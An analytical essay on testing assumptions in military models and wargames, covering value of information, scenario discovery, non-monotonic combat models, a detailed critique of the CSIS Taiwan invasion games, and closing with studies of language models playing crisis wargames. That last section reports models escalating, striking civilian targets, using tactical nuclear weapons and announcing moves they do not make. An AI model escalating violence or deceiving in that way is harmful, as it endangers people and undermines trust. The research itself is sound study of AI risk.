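A probability can have a break-even value too. Suppose the enemy has already swept the minefield, so the garrison depends on the reinforcements alone. Staying is worth 10 if they arrive on time and costs 40 if they don't, while withdrawing now is worth 0. If p is the probability that they arrive on time, the expected value of staying is

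10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

This is zero when p is 0.8. The commander should stay if p is higher than that and withdraw if it is lower. If one staff officer puts the probability at 0.85 and another at 0.95, they don't need to resolve the disagreement, because both estimates lead to the same choice.

The expected value of perfect information is the most the commander should give up to learn the truth before choosing. If the reinforcements have a 0.9 probability of arriving on time, staying is worth 5 on average. If he could learn whether they would arrive on time, he would stay and gain 10 nine times in ten, and otherwise withdraw and lose nothing. That is worth 9 on average, so the information is worth 9 − 5 = 4.

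| Probability that reinforcements arrive on time | Best choice without checking | Expected value without checking | Expected value with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Withdraw | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | Stay | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.99 | Stay | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

The information is worth most at the break-even point, rather than at even odds, which is where the commander is least sure about the reinforcements. Real investigations are never perfect, so they are worth less than these figures. If asking a port official about the convoy would reduce the payoff by the equivalent of 5, a commander whose probability is 0.9 should not ask.

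Now suppose the minefield may still be intact, and A and B each have a probability of 0.9. The defence holds with probability 0.99, so the commander stays. Learning only whether the minefield is intact would be worth nothing to him, because he would trust the reinforcements enough to stay even if the mines had gone. Yet the minefield has a total index of 10/11. The index measures the minefield's share of the uncertainty about whether the defence holds, and that uncertainty is so small that resolving all of it would be worth only 0.4. If a patrol reported that the mines had gone, information about the reinforcements would be worth 4. The commander should therefore check the minefield first if that takes almost no resources, and check on the reinforcements only if the mines have gone.

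If A and B were each true only half the time, the defence would hold with probability 0.75 and he would plan to withdraw. Learning about the minefield alone would then be worth 5, because half the time he would find it intact, stay and gain 10.

The payoffs in these calculations are also assumptions, with their own break-even values. At a probability of 0.9, staying remains the better choice until the loss from a failed defence exceeds 90. The calculations also treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 as equivalent to a certain loss of 4, which a commander responsible for the garrison's lives may reject.

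### Exploratory modelling

Analysts often don't know whether a probability is nearer 0.5 or 0.9, or can't agree on how a battle would work. Engineers can check a model of a wing against a wind tunnel and then trust its predictions, but nobody can repeat a world war to check a combat model. For such cases, Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, proposed treating each run as an experiment on the model that shows what follows from one set of assumptions. The analyst makes many runs, often with several rival models, and looks for conclusions that hold in all of them.

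Bankes invents a story about a military simulation that includes everything. It has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its owners can run only a few cases. Whenever critics find a small change that reverses a result, the owners revise the program, until it becomes too unwieldy to use and they start building a replacement. He argues that running a few variations of a complex model should not be called sensitivity analysis. In exploratory modelling, by contrast, the range of results across different assumptions is the main finding rather than a final check.

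Nobody can run every plausible model, so the analyst needs a strategy for choosing runs. One is to look for the worst cases and choose the option that does least badly in them. Another is an a fortiori argument, which makes the assumptions as unfavourable as possible to the preferred option. If a garrison holds without its minefield, it should also hold with the mines intact, so the analyst doesn't need to know the minefield's condition. *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, by Brooks, Bankes and Bennett, applies exploratory methods in a case study of weapon mix for the US Air Force.

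Thousands of runs are of little use until someone can describe the pattern in them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed scenario discovery to do this, and in 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Lempert described a version in which analysts work with a computer. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the method's scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. A scenario in this sense is a group of runs, not the single set of assumptions that the word means elsewhere.

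The analyst runs the policy under many combinations of assumptions and marks each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few assumptions, that contains mostly failures. The usual algorithm, PRIM (the patient rule induction method), starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly trims from one side the thin slice whose removal most raises the proportion of failures inside.

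A box's density is the share of its runs that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. This coverage is unrelated to coverage in an assumption audit. For the garrison, the box "minefield gone" has a coverage of 100 per cent but a density of only 50 per cent, because reinforcements arrive on time in half of those runs and prevent failure. The box "minefield gone and reinforcements late" has 100 per cent coverage and density, and its description is one a commander can use.

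In practice, boxes are rarely this tidy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software library guide, uses an example based on Bryant and Lempert's work. Of 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. The first box that PRIM finds contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage about 51 per cent. But it limits six inputs, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind. A simpler box would be easier to understand but would usually have lower density or coverage.

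In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant treats the boxes as a guide to hedging. If the garrison falls only when the mines have gone and the reinforcements are late, an extra stock of mines on the island would protect against that case. The method works without probabilities, so it can't supply them. The share of runs that fall inside a box, such as 5 per cent, doesn't indicate how likely those conditions are in the world. Because PRIM trims one side at a time, it can also overlook a pattern that appears only after two cuts, such as a policy that fails when exactly one of two assumptions is false.

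### When more strength makes the result worse

Analysts who make worst-case and a fortiori arguments usually assume that the model is monotonic, meaning that improving one side's position never harms that side. If it is, they can test just the two ends of an input's range, because these give the best and worst results. Bankes accepts that testing the extremes works for "well-behaved" models, but warns that in others a smooth change in an input can make the result jump back and forth.

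In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) showed that giving one side more capability can worsen its result, even in a simple combat model. In their model, two forces wear each other down, and each side decides when to call for reinforcements based on the state of the battle. These decisions caused the reversals, which the researchers found could be widespread and could also occur in larger, more complex models.

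A much simpler battle shows how this can happen. Suppose a garrison loses 100 soldiers an hour. Its commander counts his troops every three hours and calls for reserves if fewer than 600 remain. The reserves take four hours to arrive.

| Soldiers at the start | When the commander calls | Soldiers left when he calls | Soldiers left when reserves arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Hour 3 | 500 | 100 | Holds |
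| 950 | Hour 6 | 350 | None | Falls |
| 1,100 | Hour 6 | 500 | 100 | Holds |

With 950 soldiers, the commander still has 650 at the first count, so he waits and calls three hours later, which is too late. An analyst who tested only 800 and 1,100 would see the garrison hold in both cases and might conclude that any number between them was safe.

This is a serious problem for military planning because many analysts who don't trust a model to predict a battle still trust it to compare two weapons or two sizes of force. The 1997 journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* points out that such comparisons require a monotonic model. If adding 150 soldiers can make a side lose the battle, a comparison between two forces may depend on the analyst's choice of starting point.

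*Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001) explored the 1991 model much more widely than earlier papers, which had varied only one or two of its 18 inputs at a time. Vinyard chose nine pairs of matching inputs, such as the initial strengths of Red and Blue, and mapped the results for each pair under 16 settings of the remaining inputs. This took about 10 million simulated battles and produced 144 maps, of which 78 contained reversals. With 900 Blue soldiers at the start, Red began to win once it had about 2,800 and kept winning at higher starting strengths, but with 450 Blue soldiers, the winner changed many times as Red's starting strength rose from 700 to 1,800.

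Vinyard then added small random variations to the inputs, because real forces never match their strengths on paper exactly. He grouped the inputs into nine kinds and either fixed each kind or let it vary at random. He ran 64 of the 512 possible combinations in a fractional design, enough to separate main effects from interactions between pairs. The randomness usually smoothed out most of the reversals, but in some cases it made them worse by at least one measure. Where an analyst adds randomness, and how much, is also an assumption to test, because Lucas (1997) had already shown in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that these choices can substantially change the results.

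These results don't prove that real battles behave so erratically. The commander in the simple example loses because he counts his troops only every three hours and follows a rigid rule, and a real officer would probably notice that his force was shrinking. Reversals may come from a model's decision rules rather than from war itself, but an analyst who tests only the extremes will miss them either way. Testing several values across the range is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in a wargame with human players.

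### Variables that are not in the model

Every method described so far examines only what someone has listed. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish a model's assumptions from its input factors, the smaller set that the analyst varies, and stress that the analysis does not explore the uncertainty in the rest. They quote Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, two critics of environmental models, who warn that a sensitivity index measures the sensitivity of a parameter in an equation, not in nature.

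Suppose the island's defence also requires the garrison to be willing to fight (assumption D). The defence now holds only if D is true and at least one of A and B is true. A program that omits D in effect treats it as true in every run. If A and B are each true half the time, the program still gives each a first-order index of 1/3 and assigns the remaining third to their interaction. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so a reader could easily conclude that the analysis has explained everything.

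If the analyst added D to the model and made it true half the time, independently of the others, the defence would hold in 3/8 of cases and the variance would be 15/64. The average result would be 3/4 with D true and 0 with D false, so D's first-order index would be (9/64)/(15/64), or 60 per cent. The index for the minefield would fall from 1/3 to 1/15. Testing all 33.5 million combinations of 25 other assumptions would not have revealed this, because D would have been true in every one.

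## Testing assumptions by replaying a wargame

Most wargames run only once, so their designers never see whether a different assumption would have changed the outcome. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 that they ran 24 times for CSIS.

Two teams commanded the opposing forces for a day. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, and most games lasted about six turns. The players moved squadrons, ships and battalions on maps. Results depended on dice rolls and on tables that the designers had built from past battles and weapons tests. The teams acted only as military commanders, so the designers set political choices, such as whether Japan joined the war, as assumptions before play.

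### Choosing the excursions

For the excursions, the designers picked the assumptions that might affect the outcome most and the base-case values that were most uncertain. These are the usual criteria, but designers may misjudge both the effects and the uncertainty.

The table of major assumptions has 28 rows, and 21 of them (75 per cent) have at least one excursion, which is a high share for a game with human players. Some rows have several, for a total of 25 excursions. For example, the United States joins the war at once in the base case, but the excursions delay its bombers until the fourth day, delay all its combat forces for two weeks, or keep it out altogether.

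Seven assumptions have no excursion.

| Assumption | Value in every game | Is it reasonable to leave it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| China invades | Yes, on a day it chooses | Yes, because the sponsor's question is about an invasion |
| Taiwan resists | Strongly | No, because the result depends on it |
| Other allies help | Only Australia | Probably, because European forces would arrive late and in small numbers |
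| Japan's forces | As published plans suggest | Yes, because Japan publishes detailed figures |
| China mobilises | 30 days before the invasion | Doubtful, because it affects how much warning others get |
| China may strike American and Japanese territory | Yes | Yes, because the Chinese team can decide not to |
| Cyber and anti-satellite weapons | Moderately effective | No, because the designers had no wartime evidence for the value |

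The last row seems to qualify under the designers' own rule about uncertainty. The assumption in the row on Chinese strikes did vary in practice, since one Chinese team in the base scenario chose not to attack the bases in Japan.

The table also omits some assumptions. The designers disagreed about whether China could destroy Taiwan's underground aircraft shelters and eventually decided that the shelters would probably survive, but they mention this only in a footnote. Adding such assumptions to the list would bring coverage below 75 per cent.

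Most excursion games changed several assumptions together, although changing 25 assumptions one at a time takes only 26 games, two more than Cancian and colleagues played. They write that varying them one by one would have required over 33.5 million games, but that figure counts every combination of the assumptions. Even as a count of combinations it is too high, because it includes impossible ones, such as the United States both staying out of the war and joining it two weeks late. If each row of the table takes one value at a time, there are about 9.4 million scenarios.

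The designers had a better reason for changing several assumptions together. They wanted to know how much would have to go wrong for Taiwan before the result changed, because China did so badly in the base scenario. Combining unfavourable assumptions supports the main finding a fortiori, but doesn't show how much each one matters.

### Results by scenario type

After each game, the project's staff judged the outcome on a five-step scale from Chinese victory to Chinese defeat, with three kinds of stalemate in between.

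| Scenario type | Games | Outcome | Share of Taiwan held by China at the end | Average US combat aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 7 per cent | 270 |
| Pessimistic for Taiwan | 18 or 19 | Three Chinese defeats, the rest undecided | 17 per cent | 484 |
| Optimistic for Taiwan | 2 | Two Chinese defeats | About 2 per cent | 200 |
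| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | Chinese victory | All of it | None |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Chinese victory | Play stopped early | No total given |

The number of pessimistic games is uncertain because the paper's tallies disagree. The description of the design lists 19, including four in which a single assumption changed, but the results list 18, including three such games. One single-change game may have dropped out of the second count. The outcomes don't add up either. Three defeats and 13 stalemates make 16 games, and the stalemates are split into groups of three, seven and two, which makes 12. Adding the games from the other scenario types to 18 or 19 gives 25 or 26 games instead of 24.

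These errors don't change the main finding, because none of the tallies includes a Chinese victory in an ordinary pessimistic game. But even correct tallies couldn't be turned into probabilities, because the designers chose how many games of each type to play. If they had played 20 games in which Taiwan stood alone, China would have won most of the games.

The averages also depend on when play stopped. Base games covered about 14 days of war and pessimistic games about 21, so in the pessimistic games China had more time to take ground and the United States had more time to lose aircraft. The stopping point may also help explain why classified Pentagon games reportedly went worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues point out that many such games cover only the first few days, before most American reinforcements arrive.

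China had not won a pessimistic game, so the designers built the "Ragnarok" scenario by asking what it would need to win against both Taiwanese resistance and American intervention. They concluded that it had to neutralise American fighters and bombers. A neutral Japan would deny the fighters their bases, and without fighter escorts the bombers would be exposed to China's longest-range air-to-air missiles. After three weeks of the game, an American fleet with two carriers and 29 cruisers and destroyers tried to relieve Taiwan, and Chinese forces destroyed most of it.

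The designers were looking for the conditions necessary for a Chinese victory, but a single game shows only that China can win under these assumptions, at least by the game's rules. To find out whether China needed both conditions, they would have to play one game with a neutral Japan and effective bombers, and another with Japanese bases and no bombers.

### Whether a missile can hit ships

The JASSM-ER is a long-range cruise missile that American aircraft fire at targets on land. The designers expected the United States to have about 3,650 of them in 2026, but only about 450 LRASMs, related missiles made to sink ships. In every base game, the American team used up its LRASMs within a week.

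The base case assumed that the JASSM-ER could also hit ships, though not very well. After several games, the designers realised that the outcome depended heavily on this. They went back to the published evidence and found it unclear, with little more than hints in Navy budget documents. They made the missile's anti-ship ability a test variable and removed that ability in all the pessimistic games.

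Replaying the game corrected the designers' first guess about what mattered, but only because the base case let players fire the JASSM-ER at ships. If the designers had assumed from the start that the missile couldn't hit ships, no team would have tried, and probably nobody would have noticed how much depended on the assumption. Repeated play is better at exposing assumptions that give players an option than those that take one away.

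Three of the reported games changed only this assumption. One ended in a Chinese defeat and two in stalemates leaning against China, compared with two defeats and one such stalemate in the base scenario. This is weak evidence that the missile matters. If it made no difference and three of these six games were going to end in a Chinese defeat anyway, at least two of those defeats would fall among the base games half the time by chance.

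The stronger evidence is the number of long-range missiles the United States can fire at ships, which falls from about 4,100 to 450 without the JASSM-ER. But those numbers are inputs to the game, and anyone could compare them without playing it.

The games also showed how players responded. When the JASSM-ER couldn't hit ships, American teams fired it at Chinese ports and air bases, and sent aircraft with shorter-range weapons closer to the fleet. In half the pessimistic games, they attacked air bases on the Chinese mainland and destroyed between 66 and 748 aircraft. No American team had done this in the base games, although the rules allowed it. Doubt about one missile may therefore affect whether American commanders want to bomb a nuclear power's territory. Most of those games had other pessimistic assumptions too, so the missile may not be the only reason for the attacks.

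The effect of the assumption also depends on the rules of engagement. In three pessimistic games, the president had forbidden strikes on the mainland, which left the JASSM-ER few targets other than captured ports and airfields on Taiwan. Cancian and colleagues judge that the missile's inability to hit ships matters more in that case.

### How well ships defend themselves

In the base case, a warship fires two interceptors at each supersonic missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Both miss 9 per cent of the time. The designers also assumed that 15 per cent of attacking missiles fail early, that jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70 per cent of those that get past the interceptors, and that 10 per cent miss anyway. The share that hits is then

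0.85 × 0.09 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 missiles in 100. The designers added a one-in-twenty chance of a disastrous failure by the defenders, such as a crew that doesn't react in time. With that included, an average of 5.6 per cent of subsonic missiles and 7.4 per cent of supersonic ones hit their targets.

Real ships have done much worse. Cancian and colleagues cite a 2020 study of cruise missile attacks on warships since 1967. Against ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27 per cent) hit. The excursion used a hit rate of 25 per cent.

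The excursion is therefore close to the historical record, while the base case lets through only about a quarter as many missiles. This is hard to reconcile with defining the base case as the most likely value, and the designers call the 70 per cent figure for interceptors optimistic. Missiles also tend to do better in tests than in combat. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that the American AIM-7 air-to-air missile would hit 71 per cent of the time, but it hit 9 per cent of the time in combat.

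The base case has some merit, since many ships in the historical record had no modern interceptors. In 2023 and 2024, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down dozens of missiles and drones fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, and no missile hit any of the destroyers. But those attacks were far smaller than the ones in the game.

The main finding probably doesn't depend on which value is right. Weak defences hurt China more, because it has more ships within reach of enemy missiles, so the base case may understate Taiwan's chances. The value matters more to a navy deciding where to send its destroyers, though how much depends on the size of the attack. In the designers' worked example, Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at three American warships, and the dice produce one hit on each ship, which puts the whole group out of action. At the excursion's rate, 24 missiles would hit, with the same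 result. If only ten missiles were fired, an average of about 0.7 would hit at the base rate and 2.5 at the excursion's, which might decide whether the ships survive.

The games can't isolate the effect of weak ship defences, because both optimistic games combined them with other changes, three in one game and six in the other. The United States lost an average of 8 ships in these games, compared with 17 in the base scenario, even though ships were easier to sink. The fighting was also shorter, and in one game the carriers started farther from China, so the averages alone would give the false impression that weak defences reduce losses.

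### The assumption that Taiwan fights

Cancian and colleagues list four conditions for defeating an invasion of Taiwan. The first is that Taiwan resists vigorously. They write that without this resistance "the rest is futile", but Taiwan resisted strongly in every game.

The designers knew that their assumption that Taiwan would resist was doubtful. Finland and Ukraine fought hard against long odds, but Denmark and Thailand gave up soon after they were invaded in the Second World War, and there have been reports of Chinese agents in Taiwan's armed forces. The designers left the assumption fixed because an immediate surrender would leave no war to game.

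That is a good reason not to play out an immediate surrender, since nobody needs a wargame to learn that China wins if Taiwan gives up on the first day. But resistance can also fail in ways that still leave a war to simulate. The government might surrender in the third week, some garrisons might give up while others fight on, or half the reservists might stay at home.

The designers did vary two related assumptions. One excursion cut the fighting power of Taiwan's army by a quarter, and another froze most of its units for the first turn. A unit with poor morale might perform much like one with poor training, so these games give some evidence about weak resistance. However, neither excursion let the defence collapse as the war went on. The troops never lost the will to fight, a factor that RAND criticised other military simulations for leaving out.

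The designers also argue that a decision to surrender can't usefully be gamed because it is political. But they fixed other political decisions before play, and could have done the same with surrender by asking how long Taiwan must hold out before the invasion has clearly failed.

In two of the three base games, the Chinese troops ashore ran out of supplies within 10 days, and in the third their position was hopeless by day 21. Most of the pessimistic games were still undecided when play stopped, 14 to 35 days into the war. These results suggest that "strong resistance" means holding on for one to three weeks in the base scenario, and perhaps for months if several things go wrong. The Taiwanese would have to hold out longest in the pessimistic games, when their morale would be under the most strain, and a long wait for American help might make surrender more likely. The main finding is weakest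 on this point, and more games could have explored it.

### What 24 games can separate

Cancian and colleagues end their results with a scorecard that rates each of the 25 excursions by which side it helps and by how much, in four grades from marginal to decisive. They could not have calculated these ratings from the outcomes of only 24 games. Even if luck played no part and the effects simply added up, they would have had to solve for 26 unknowns, the 25 effects and a baseline.

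Changing several assumptions at once made the problem worse. Fifteen pessimistic games combined the JASSM-ER assumption with at least three others. Twelve of them had late or reduced American forces, and 12 had weaker or slower Taiwanese forces, so at least nine had both. At most three games can show what happens when the Americans are late but the Taiwanese perform as expected. Because every pessimistic game removed the JASSM-ER's ability to hit ships, none shows how much a late American start matters when the missile can hit them.

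Results also varied because of the players. In one game, the Chinese team tried to defend its own coast while invading Taiwan and lost its whole invasion fleet in the first turn. The designers note that they would have reached a badly mistaken conclusion if that had been the only game. They also compare two games that were set up the same except for the competence of Taiwan's army. One set of players fired their missiles quickly and the other saved them, for reasons unrelated to the army's competence.

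The base scenario gives a rough measure of this variation. Its three games had identical assumptions, yet the United States lost between 168 and 372 aircraft. With an average of 270, that implies a standard deviation of about 100, although three games can't measure it precisely. If σ is the standard deviation and an analyst plays n games with each of two values of an assumption, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

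√(2σ²/n)

With three games at each value, the standard error of the difference is about 82 aircraft, so a real difference of 100 would be hard to tell from luck. The analyst would need eight games at each value to reduce the standard error to 50, at which point a difference of 100 would stand out. Testing this one assumption would then take 16 games, two-thirds of the whole project. Spreading the changes across games in a planned pattern would be far more efficient, but not all the excursions can be combined.

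Using the same players throughout would reduce some of the variation, but they would learn from one game to the next. The designers used a core group for some games and brought in outsiders for others. The outsiders tried strategies that had not occurred to the designers, and some of these worked. Several outsiders who had served in the Pacific also pointed out that the United States always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the designers added some. Cancian and colleagues write in their summary that the same rules applied from the first game to the last, but later acknowledge slight changes like this one. The changes probably made the later games more realistic but somewhat harder to compare with the earlier ones.

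The designers describe their conclusions as qualitative judgements, informed by watching how each game unfolded, and don't claim to have identified causes. Such judgements are a reasonable basis for saying that Japanese bases matter more than the skill of American pilots, since about 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost in the base games were on the ground. Ranking two assumptions of similar importance would need stronger evidence.

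### Nuclear weapons and blockades

All 24 games shared the premise that nobody would use nuclear weapons. For *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), the same three designers added nuclear weapons to the invasion game, moved it to 2028 and ran it 15 times. They found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. A clear Chinese defeat, the most common result in the earlier series' base scenario, is therefore also the situation in which a Chinese team was most tempted to escalate. The earlier series supports the conclusion that Taiwan survives if the war stays conventional.

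CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a third series, of 26 games, which dealt with a Chinese blockade instead of an invasion. Each game covered up to 20 weeks in weekly turns. The designers organised the series around two assumptions: how far China escalates, from boarding merchant ships to attacking American bases in Japan, and how far Taiwan and the United States go in response. They arranged the combinations in a grid and tested changes to other assumptions along its diagonals. This makes the interaction between the two main assumptions easier to see than in the invasion games.

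In 19 of the 26 games, the designers fixed both sides' escalation levels in advance. In five others, the teams could choose, and some escalated to a high level of violence while others found a way to stop. The briefing doesn't account for the remaining two. The fixed games show how a given level of violence affects Taiwan's supplies. Whether players would stay at that level can only be seen in the games where they could choose, and five are too few to estimate how often they would.

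The designers also calculated, without players, how long Taiwan's electricity would last if no ships got through, under three assumptions about its preparations. With present stocks, coal runs out in week nine and output falls to 20 per cent of normal. If Taiwan gives up coal and nuclear power and relies more on natural gas, output reaches that level in week eight. If it prepares well, output in the same week is still 80 per cent. This is an ordinary one-at-a-time test, and it needs no players because the result doesn't depend on their decisions.

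In one game with players, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys. Electricity fell to a low of 35 per cent, then recovered as convoys got through, but more than 100 merchant ships were lost. The recovery depended on people continuing to send convoys after heavy losses, which nobody could have predicted by calculating coal stocks.

### Experimental wargames

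Political scientists have studied decisions with a stricter design, the experimental wargame, in which several groups play the same scenario with one planned difference, called a treatment. Cancian and colleagues describe a series by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which an enemy shot down an American aircraft. In some games the aircraft was a drone, and in others it had a pilot, whose fate also varied. Lin-Greenberg concluded that losing a drone leads to less escalation. Because little else differed between the games, the treatment is more likely to explain the result than it would be if five things had changed at once.

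If the experimenter also assigns enough players to treatments at random, cautious and aggressive players should be spread fairly evenly between the treatments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect a nuclear crisis. Players who feared a weakness in their own nuclear command systems didn't rush to strike first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident that they could disable the enemy's systems.

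Experimenters can recruit on this scale only if the game is short and simple. Lin-Greenberg's question needed one incident and a discussion of how to respond, whereas the invasion game needed a full day, two maps and rules for everything from submarines to airfield repairs. An experiment also has fixed assumptions. A lost drone might provoke a stronger response if the two countries were already at war, and Lin-Greenberg's comparison can't show that unless some groups play a wartime scenario.

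### Whether a wargame can test a hypothesis

Wargame designers disagree about how much analysis a game can support. Jon Compton, a Pentagon analyst, argued in 2019 that designers should take responsibility for solving a problem. He wants them to build models from evidence, have experts check the design, and then have a small group play the game repeatedly. Cancian and colleagues followed this approach.

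Peter Perla, who co-wrote *Wargame Pathologies*, replied with several colleagues that a game can't bear that responsibility alone. In what he calls the "cycle of research", researchers use wargames to raise questions, then investigate them through analysis and military exercises. Ed McGrady, another experienced designer, went further and argued that wargames work best as a way of telling stories and shouldn't be treated as a method of analysis. Compton answered in 2022 with a short piece of fiction comparing his method with a seminar-style game.

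Cancian and colleagues think that no purpose for a wargame is better than another, and that problems arise when people use a game for a purpose it wasn't designed for. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a game can test a hypothesis.

Whether replaying a wargame can test a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is about. A wargame can test whether American commanders are more likely to attack the Chinese mainland if their missiles can't hit ships, because this is a claim about decisions, as long as enough groups play both versions and nothing else changes. The claim that the Chinese fleet survives longer if the missiles can't hit ships is partly about decisions and partly about the designers' tables, so a computer could test much of it faster than players can. Replaying the game can't establish whether the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship, which has to be tested on a range.

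A single game can also disprove a sweeping claim, within the limits of the game's rules. If somebody says that Taiwan can't survive an invasion no matter what the United States does, one credible game in which Taiwan survives shows that the claim depends on some assumption, which analysts can then try to identify.

The designers followed Compton, but the history of the JASSM-ER assumption fits Perla's account at least as well. Playing the game showed that the missile mattered, the designers searched the published evidence and found no clear answer, and further games showed how players might cope without it. The next step in Perla's cycle would be a test in which the Air Force fires a JASSM-ER at a moving ship.

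## Wargames played by language models

Measuring the effect of one assumption in the CSIS invasion game would have taken about 16 games, each occupying two teams for a day. If language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replace the players, a computer can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Designers can then vary many assumptions, alone or together, and repeat each scenario often enough to distinguish an effect from chance. But they also have to assume that the models decide as human players would.

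### How a game works

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model received a written role and a description of the crisis, such as a race for rare minerals or a test of an alliance. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, and its president is cautious and worries about his image. State Beta has the bigger army and an unpredictable leader with a taste for dramatic gestures. The models chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

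In every turn, each model first writes an assessment of the situation and then predicts the opponent's next move. It announces an action and chooses one, which may differ from the one announced. Both sides choose at the same time. A program then compares the two values and gives territory to the side with the higher one, in proportion to the gap. It also reduces both sides' forces. At nuclear levels, the program sometimes moves an action one to three steps up the list to simulate an accident, and reports the accident only to the side that had it. Both models see the results before the next turn. A side wins outright when its lead in territory reaches 5 points. Otherwise, play stops at a turn limit.

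Some games also use a language model for adjudication. In Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, copies of one model play six nations for 14 turns, and a "world model" summarizes what happened after each turn. The summary can change what the players do next, so the world model adds its own assumptions to the game, much as AI judges do when they score red-team attacks.

Roles, crises, action lists and scoring rules are text or short pieces of code. A designer can change any of them in minutes and rerun the whole series of games, which isn't possible with human players.

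### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns. The team varied the model, using five, and the opening situation, using three: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. All five models escalated to some degree, even from the neutral start, and the timing was hard to predict. The study had no human players for comparison.

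In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same crisis separately. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted with changes in the scenario. The choices also depended on whether a model decided for its team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players, and these discussions were implausibly harmonious.

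They also found that describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. A designer who varied the leaders' personalities in a sensitivity analysis of such a game would therefore find no effect, and might conclude that personality doesn't matter in a crisis when in fact it only made no difference to the models' behavior.

Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to study which targets models choose. He ran 90 simulations, ten for each combination of three models and three regions. The average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation was 3.5 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1, 1.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.9 for Google's Gemini-2.5. These averages did not differ significantly between crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, although ten runs per combination could easily miss a moderate effect. Strikes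 on targets with both civilian and military uses did vary by region for two of the models.

Drinkall left the action list fixed, and he acknowledges that it may have encouraged aggression, because 15 of its 30 actions are attacks, five of them on civilian targets. With six nations taking three actions a turn, a simulation has 252 choices, so a player that picked at random would choose about 42 civilian strikes. All three models chose far fewer, so their strikes can't be the result of picking at random from the list. The list may still have led the models to treat the game as one about bombing. Drinkall could test this by running the simulations again with five attacks on the list instead of 15.

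### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

Payne added features that the earlier games lacked, including announcements that a player did not have to honour, a lasting memory of the worst deceptions, and accidents. His best-known result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent).

That figure depends partly on how he counts, since a game qualifies if either side takes an action with a value of 450 or more. Counting each side separately gives 32 out of 42, or 76 per cent. Two of the actions above 450 are threats to launch a strategic strike, so the count could include players who threatened a strike but never launched one. Accidents could also turn a threat into a strike, because the action one step above "Nuclear Threat" is "Limited Nuclear Use". The models still don't look peaceful, because no player in any of the 21 games chose any of the eight actions that involved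 a concession.

The scoring rule matters more. The side that takes the more violent action gains territory, and territory decides who wins. Payne also discounted strategic nuclear threats until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. He meant this to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but it also gives a player who relies on threats a reason to use a tactical weapon first. He reports no games under a different rule, such as one in which a country that launches a nuclear strike loses its allies.

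He did vary the time available. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Average value of its actions, open-ended | Average value, with a deadline | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

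Only GPT-5.2 changed much. It reached 450 in one of its six open-ended appearances (17 per cent) and in all eight with a deadline. If those nine cases had been distributed at random across the 14 appearances, they would have included all eight with a deadline only about three times in 1,000. The true odds are less extreme because two of the open-ended appearances come from one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, but chance is still a poor explanation.

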